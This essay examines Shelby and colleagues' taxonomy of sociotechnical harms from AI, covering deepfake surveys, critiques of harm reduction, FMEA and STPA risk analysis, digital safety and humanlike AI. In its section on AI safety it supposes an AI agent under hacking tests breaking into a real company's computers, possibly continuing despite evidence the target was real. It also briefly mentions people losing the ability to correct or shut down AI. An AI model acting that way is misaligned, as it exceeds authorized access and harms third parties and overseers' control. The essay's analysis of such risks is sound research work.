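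Shelby's three-country survey measured attitudes to AI-generated sexual deepfakes, using short fictional scenarios that varied the target and what the creator did with the images. Respondents strongly condemned the deepfakes, even though few knew much about the technology. They considered deepfakes of an intimate partner less acceptable than deepfakes of a celebrity, and were somewhat more tolerant of images for personal use than of images for distribution.

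These answers suggest that victims may struggle to be taken seriously in some cases, such as when the victim is famous or the creator never shared the image. They don't measure how many people such images have harmed. A product reviewer who records only "technology-facilitated violence" would miss the differences between these cases. Shelby and the other researchers call for better data governance, sex education that covers digital life, and restorative justice, in addition to technical and punitive measures.

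People may also disagree about what counts as reducing harm. Shelby and colleagues ran a workshop with 15 artists from ten countries who use image generators in their work. According to the abstract on Google Research's page, some of the artists theorized that the models themselves are harmed when engineers remove glitches or companies restrict what the models can produce. A company might count the same restrictions as safety improvements. To reduce harm, the artists suggested more transparency and sharing control over the models more widely. Fifteen artists can't represent everyone affected by image generators, and people who appear in deepfakes would probably want more restrictions.

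### Repair, and who controls the system

When an algorithm causes harm, the organization in charge can repair it, stop using it or give other people more say over it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes repair as the dominant approach in research and policy proposals. Repair keeps a system running and corrects its flaws, which are often defined by a narrow measure. This works well enough when people want a product but it works poorly for them, as with captions that lack punctuation. It doesn't help someone who objects to the product's purpose, such as an applicant who doesn't want software to judge their personality from their face.

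*Terms-we-Serve-with* (2022) proposes changing the agreement between people and the companies whose systems they use. It starts from the premise that clicking "I agree" on terms of service is rarely real consent and often leaves people powerless when an algorithm harms them. The new agreement would help the people involved anticipate harm and hold someone accountable for it. The proposal builds on feminist work about internet rights and aims to dismantle the power relations that lead to harm. For hiring software, such an agreement might let applicants refuse video analysis without losing their chance at the job, correct their transcripts, and take complaints to someone who can reverse a decision. Getting a company to sign would be difficult because the people who most need such terms usually have the least bargaining power.

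Critics of harm reduction think this imbalance is the main problem. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, compares the usual approach to whac-a-mole, because each harm that a company deals with eventually comes back. One example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon removed markers of identity to try to avoid bias, but it had trained the tool on ten years of data from a male-dominated industry, and the tool marked applicants down for any sign that they were women. Johnson discusses a proposal by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang to instead deliberately give more weight to applicants from groups the industry has excluded. Johnson thinks even this isn't enough without a wider change in who holds power and gets opportunities in the technology sector.

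Another of Johnson's examples comes from Mike Ananny, a communications scholar who helped investigate exam-monitoring software at the University of Southern California. The software made more errors with dark-skinned students. The cause could be the training data, the assumption that every student has a quiet room, teachers who trusted the software's warnings, or a university that relied on large classes and as little staff time as possible. Better training data would address only the first. A reviewer using the taxonomy could quite precisely describe what happened to the students as a quality-of-service harm that might become allocative if it affected their grades. But the taxonomy classifies harms by their effects, so the reviewer would still have to work out which cause to address and who could address it.

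DeVrio and colleagues study how people respond to algorithmic harm when they have no direct control over the system. They collected 96 cases containing 169 responses. Some people protect themselves within the system, as food delivery workers in China did by taking faster shortcuts instead of the suggested routes. This can help immediately, but the system limits what they can achieve. For example, users who tried to correct hotel scores on Booking.com couldn't push a score below 2.5, the algorithm's minimum. Other people put pressure on whoever is in charge. After protests against algorithmically generated A-level exam scores, officials replaced them with grades from teachers. DeVrio's team didn't assess how well the different responses work, so the cases don't show how often pressure succeeds.

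They also cite Ali Alkhatib's argument that algorithmic harm comes from structural power, so reducing harm requires taking power away from algorithmic systems. This is probably too sweeping to explain every harm in the taxonomy. Badly punctuated captions, for example, can mostly be fixed by improving the punctuation, although who gets to make that a priority depends partly on power. The argument is much more convincing for systems people can't refuse, such as welfare screening or exam monitoring.

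Shelby and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call for social and cultural change as well as technical fixes, and they want communities to have a larger part in defining harm. But they wrote the taxonomy for practitioners, many of whom can change a model but can't cancel a product or alter a company's business. Similarly, 87.5% of the fairness measures that Rismani's team collected assess the model or its output. A review that used the taxonomy could partly address the criticism by recording, next to each harm, who has the authority to stop the system and whether the people it affects have any say in that decision.

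## How does the taxonomy relate to ideas of AI safety?

"Safety" means at least three things in work on AI. Safety engineers look for ways a system could cause damage, ideally before anybody uses it. Digital safety researchers try to protect people from attacks such as scams, stalking and account hacking. Other researchers want to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as people permanently losing control of it. Shelby has worked on safety engineering and digital safety. Any link between the taxonomy and work on preventing catastrophe is mostly an inference from the taxonomy's contents.

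### Scoring failures one at a time

Engineers have used Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. The analyst breaks a system or process into parts and works out how each part could fail. For the video interview software discussed earlier, an analysis with invented scores might go like this:

1. List what the system has to do. One function is to transcribe applicants' answers.
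2. Identify a way the function could fail. The software garbles the answers of people who speak certain dialects.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. Good applicants get a low ranking, which scores 7.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur. The developers trained the software mostly on one dialect, which scores 6.
5. Identify how someone could detect the failure and score the chance of that. A recruiter spot-checks a few transcripts and would probably miss the pattern, which scores 8.
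6. Multiply the scores to get a Risk Priority Number: 7 × 6 × 8 = 336, out of a possible 1,000.
7. Choose remedies, giving priority to the failures with the highest numbers.

A failure that people are unlikely to notice is more dangerous, so it should get a high detection score, as it does in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). But the preprint of an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), describes the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected. On that scale, the 8 would become a 3 and the total would be 126. If the supplier then tested the software on every dialect, making the failure easy to catch, the detection score would rise to 9 and the total to 378. On the usual scale, the same improvement would cut the total from 336 to 84. The preprint's wording is probably a mistake, but anyone who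 followed it would give software a worse score for being better tested.

Even with the right scale, multiplying the scores can produce odd priorities. *Beyond the ML Model* analyzes a filter that removes sensitive data from an image generator's training set. It scores a complete failure to filter at 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, and filtering that removes too much and leaves the training set too small at 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. A company that strictly followed these scores would deal with the small training set before the failure to remove sensitive data.

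### Working back from losses

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers have used in aviation and at NASA, doesn't score likelihood at all. The analyst starts with what people could lose and works back to how the system might cause it:

1. Ask who has a stake in the system, what they value and what they could lose. Then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
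3. For each instruction, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

With the interview software, one possible loss is an applicant's fair chance at a job. It would be unsafe for the recruiter to reject someone before anyone had checked the transcript. This could happen because the recruiter never hears the recording and the applicant never sees the transcript, so neither can spot a transcription error. The ranking program and the recruiter might both be doing what the company expects. For this reason, safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, as does Rismani's team in *Measuring What Matters*.

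The taxonomy could help at the first step of STPA by suggesting losses the analyst hasn't thought of. It could also help at the third step of FMEA, where the analyst has to say what a failure would do and to whom. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, which Rismani and colleagues posted in the same month as the taxonomy, called for taxonomies of harm, failure and hazard to provide this kind of guidance.

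They have not really tested the combination, though. The team showed the taxonomy to 15 artists in a workshop for *Beyond the ML Model*, but based its list of losses on what artists and developers said they valued. The six losses were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Privacy isn't on the list, although people whose photos end up in training data could lose it. An analyst who started from the taxonomy would have found privacy violations in it and might have included those people from the beginning.

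### Do these methods work for AI?

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, the team's 2023 paper at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, draws on interviews with 30 people who managed, assessed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Their existing methods were fairly improvised, and they didn't agree on what a risk was. Some looked for harm to people, others for human rights violations or breaches of their company's AI principles. One product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harms and engineers about failures.

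The practitioners strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure. But none of them were experts in safety engineering, and the interviewer spent only about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that the methods would work, though it is a reason to try them.

The obstacles practitioners described are more convincing because they come from experience. Companies reward teams for launching products, and some let teams skip ethical review. The people who find a problem may have no power to fix it. One researcher couldn't say whether some future risks were 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA scores hard to assign. STPA avoids that difficulty, but fewer practitioners knew anything like it, and it requires more coordination between teams. Both methods are also harder to apply to a general-purpose model,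 because the analyst doesn't know how people will use it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can determine whether a product should exist.

*Beyond the ML Model* applies both methods to an image generator at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and a filmmaker's use of that product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures, of which 12 had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words that particular social groups use. The generator could then work less well for artists from those groups, which would be a quality-of-service harm.

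STPA revealed the same problem and some organizational ones. For instance, the responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Testing only the finished model could reveal the bad output but probably not this cause.

The team did all this without detailed information about the model, which is encouraging because many product teams lack it too. They checked their results against published research to see which problems were new, but they did not follow a real product to see which problems occurred. The study therefore shows that the methods can generate plausible warnings, but not how many are correct.

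### Protecting people from attacks

In digital safety, the danger usually comes from another person. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users*, an article about more than nine years of work at Google, defines at-risk users as people who are more likely to be attacked through technology or who suffer disproportionately when they are. These users include survivors of partner abuse, content creators and people involved in political campaigns.

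A product can be unsafe even when it works as its designers intended, as in the taxonomy's example of a woman whose car someone else was controlling through an app. An engineer using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could anticipate this, but only by including a former partner among the people who might send the car instructions.

Digital safety researchers also study what people need after an attack. Shelby's publications listed by Google Research include an analysis of Reddit posts by people seeking help with image-based sexual abuse, drawn from more than 100,000 such posts. Another study is about the help people want before, during and after a financial scam. Researchers can use the taxonomy to classify what happened to these people, but it wasn't designed to help them recover.

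Shelby and two of the taxonomy's co-authors, Henne and Rismani, were among the eleven organizers of "What is Safety?", a November 2024 workshop at CSCW, a conference on how people use computers to work together. According to CSCW's *Workshops* page (2024), researchers in the field use several definitions of safety, some contradictory, and this confusion wastes effort on designing ways to reduce harm. *Advancing Interdisciplinary Approaches to Online Safety Research* (2025) still described the research as fragmented.

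A social network that requires everyone to prove their identity might reduce scams, but it could endanger a stalking victim if it leaked the records. The taxonomy would help the teams involved describe both harms in the same terms, but they would still have to decide which risk to accept.

### When AI seems human

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) is based on seven online focus groups held in October and November 2023 with 30 US technology workers. They worked in engineering, product management, policy, writing, communications and user experience. In each two-hour session, participants voted on deliberately simple statements, such as that humanlike AI had made their job easier, and then discussed their answers. Google Research's page also lists what appears to be a version for CHI 2026, whose abstract mentions 31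 workers instead of 30.

The team identified six hazards:

| Hazard | What workers described |
|---|---|
| Additional labor | Staff keep rewriting guidelines as the models change |
| Miscalibrated trust | Fluent answers make errors harder to notice |
| Believability | Fraudsters produce realistic identity documents |
| Worse user experience and social interaction | A researcher has to convince interviewees that she is human |
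| Unequal AI literacy | People who know little about AI overestimate what it can do |
| Worker replacement | Communications staff fear losing their jobs |

Díaz and colleagues then mapped a chain from humanlike features to hazards to possible harms. They treat anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things, as one hazard among several. This makes sense because a fluent but false report can mislead someone who never thinks of the software as human. Starting the chain with features also gives designers something to change, since they can alter a chatbot's tone more easily than human psychology.

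Participants' concerns depended heavily on their jobs. Of 35 quotes about abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers, although only three participants were policy analysts. Engineers usually design the tests for AI systems, so a company that leaves the choice of tests to them could easily overlook fraud. Because the study had so few people in each role, it is better evidence of this kind of blind spot than of how common any hazard is.

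Some of the hazards are hard to distinguish from harms. One policy analyst left a job because she couldn't keep up with the number of AI-generated identity documents. This adverse experience meets Shelby's definition of a harm, but it doesn't fit neatly under the sub-type of increased labor, which concerns people for whom a product works badly because of who they are.

### What the taxonomy can say about an AI that exceeds its limits

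Much work on preventing catastrophe concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The taxonomy isn't designed for alignment work, since it classifies harms by their effects and has no categories for why a system acted as it did.

The sub-type "loss of agency or social control" concerns things like profiling and people's control over their own lives. The related measures in *Measuring What Matters* include how far an AI system's advice shifts a person's decisions and how much control users feel they have. Despite the similar wording, humanity losing control of AI would be a different problem, in which people could no longer correct the systems or switch them off.

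Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills on simulated targets, and the agent breaks into another company's real computers. If the agent copied customer records, a reviewer could use the taxonomy to record a privacy violation. The cost of repairing the computers would be harder to classify, since the definition of allocative harm requires the victims to belong to a marginalized group.

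The reviewer would record the same harms whatever the cause. The testers might have left an internet connection open by mistake. The agent might have treated the real company as part of the simulation, or it might have continued despite clear evidence that the target was real. An open connection calls for a better test setup, while continuing despite that evidence might be a reason not to release the model. STPA could help with the open connection and with the testers' lack of feedback about what the agent was doing. Finding out why the agent continued would require alignment research.

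If the agent broke in but harmed nobody, the break-in would fall outside the taxonomy. A researcher worried about catastrophe might still consider it very important, because a more capable agent could do the same thing with much worse results.

FMEA scores have a similar weakness. A failure that could kill everyone would get the maximum severity of 10. If the analyst considered it extremely unlikely (1) and almost impossible to detect (10), it would score 100, which is lower than the score for the filter that left an image generator with too little training data.

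### Should present harms come first?

One argument for prioritizing present harms is that people are already suffering from them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that automated systems harmed people long before generative AI, and can harm marginalized groups even when operating normally. Participants in a workshop described in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* wanted safety frameworks to focus more on human and environmental welfare than on reducing risks to companies. There is also some reason to worry about who defines safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzes how leading generative AI companies use public statements about safety to establish their authority and legitimacy.

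Díaz and colleagues touch on this debate when, in discussing words like "humanlikeness", they cite a warning that vague terms can draw attention away from pressing problems and toward abstract future technologies. This is hardly a position on catastrophic risk. Shelby is also one of the 57 authors dblp lists for *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), too many to treat its arguments as Shelby's own. Andrew Smart, who co-wrote the taxonomy, has addressed the debate more explicitly. According to MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, Smart and colleagues ran a 2024 conference session that aimed to broaden AI safety beyond alignment and existential risk.

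Present harms could also add up to a catastrophe. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes how people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the ability to shape their collective future, even if every system works as designed. If this is right, the taxonomy's category of societal harm is relevant to catastrophe as well as everyday products. A reviewer would still need a way to tell when a gradual loss was becoming irreversible, which a list of harms doesn't provide.

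The main argument on the other side is that a review of past research will miss unprecedented risks. The taxonomy can include harms that researchers predicted but that haven't happened yet. However, it covers only harms described in its sources by mid-2022, and none of the team's search terms mentioned alignment or control. The taxonomy is still a reasonable starting point for reviewing a hiring tool. But it is a poor basis for judging whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the harm many people suffer now doesn't reduce that risk.

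AI ethics and AI safety share some concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted the risks in AI ethics papers into 60 detailed categories and those in AI safety papers into 56. Both fields discuss malicious use, poor global coordination and a lack of transparency about data. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting of researchers from both fields.

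Simply adding the safety categories to Shelby's taxonomy would be a mistake, though. Several of them, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and brittle representations, describe how a system fails without specifying who is harmed. A company investigating the agent's break-in would do better to keep one record of what went wrong in the system and its testing, and another of what happened to the people affected.
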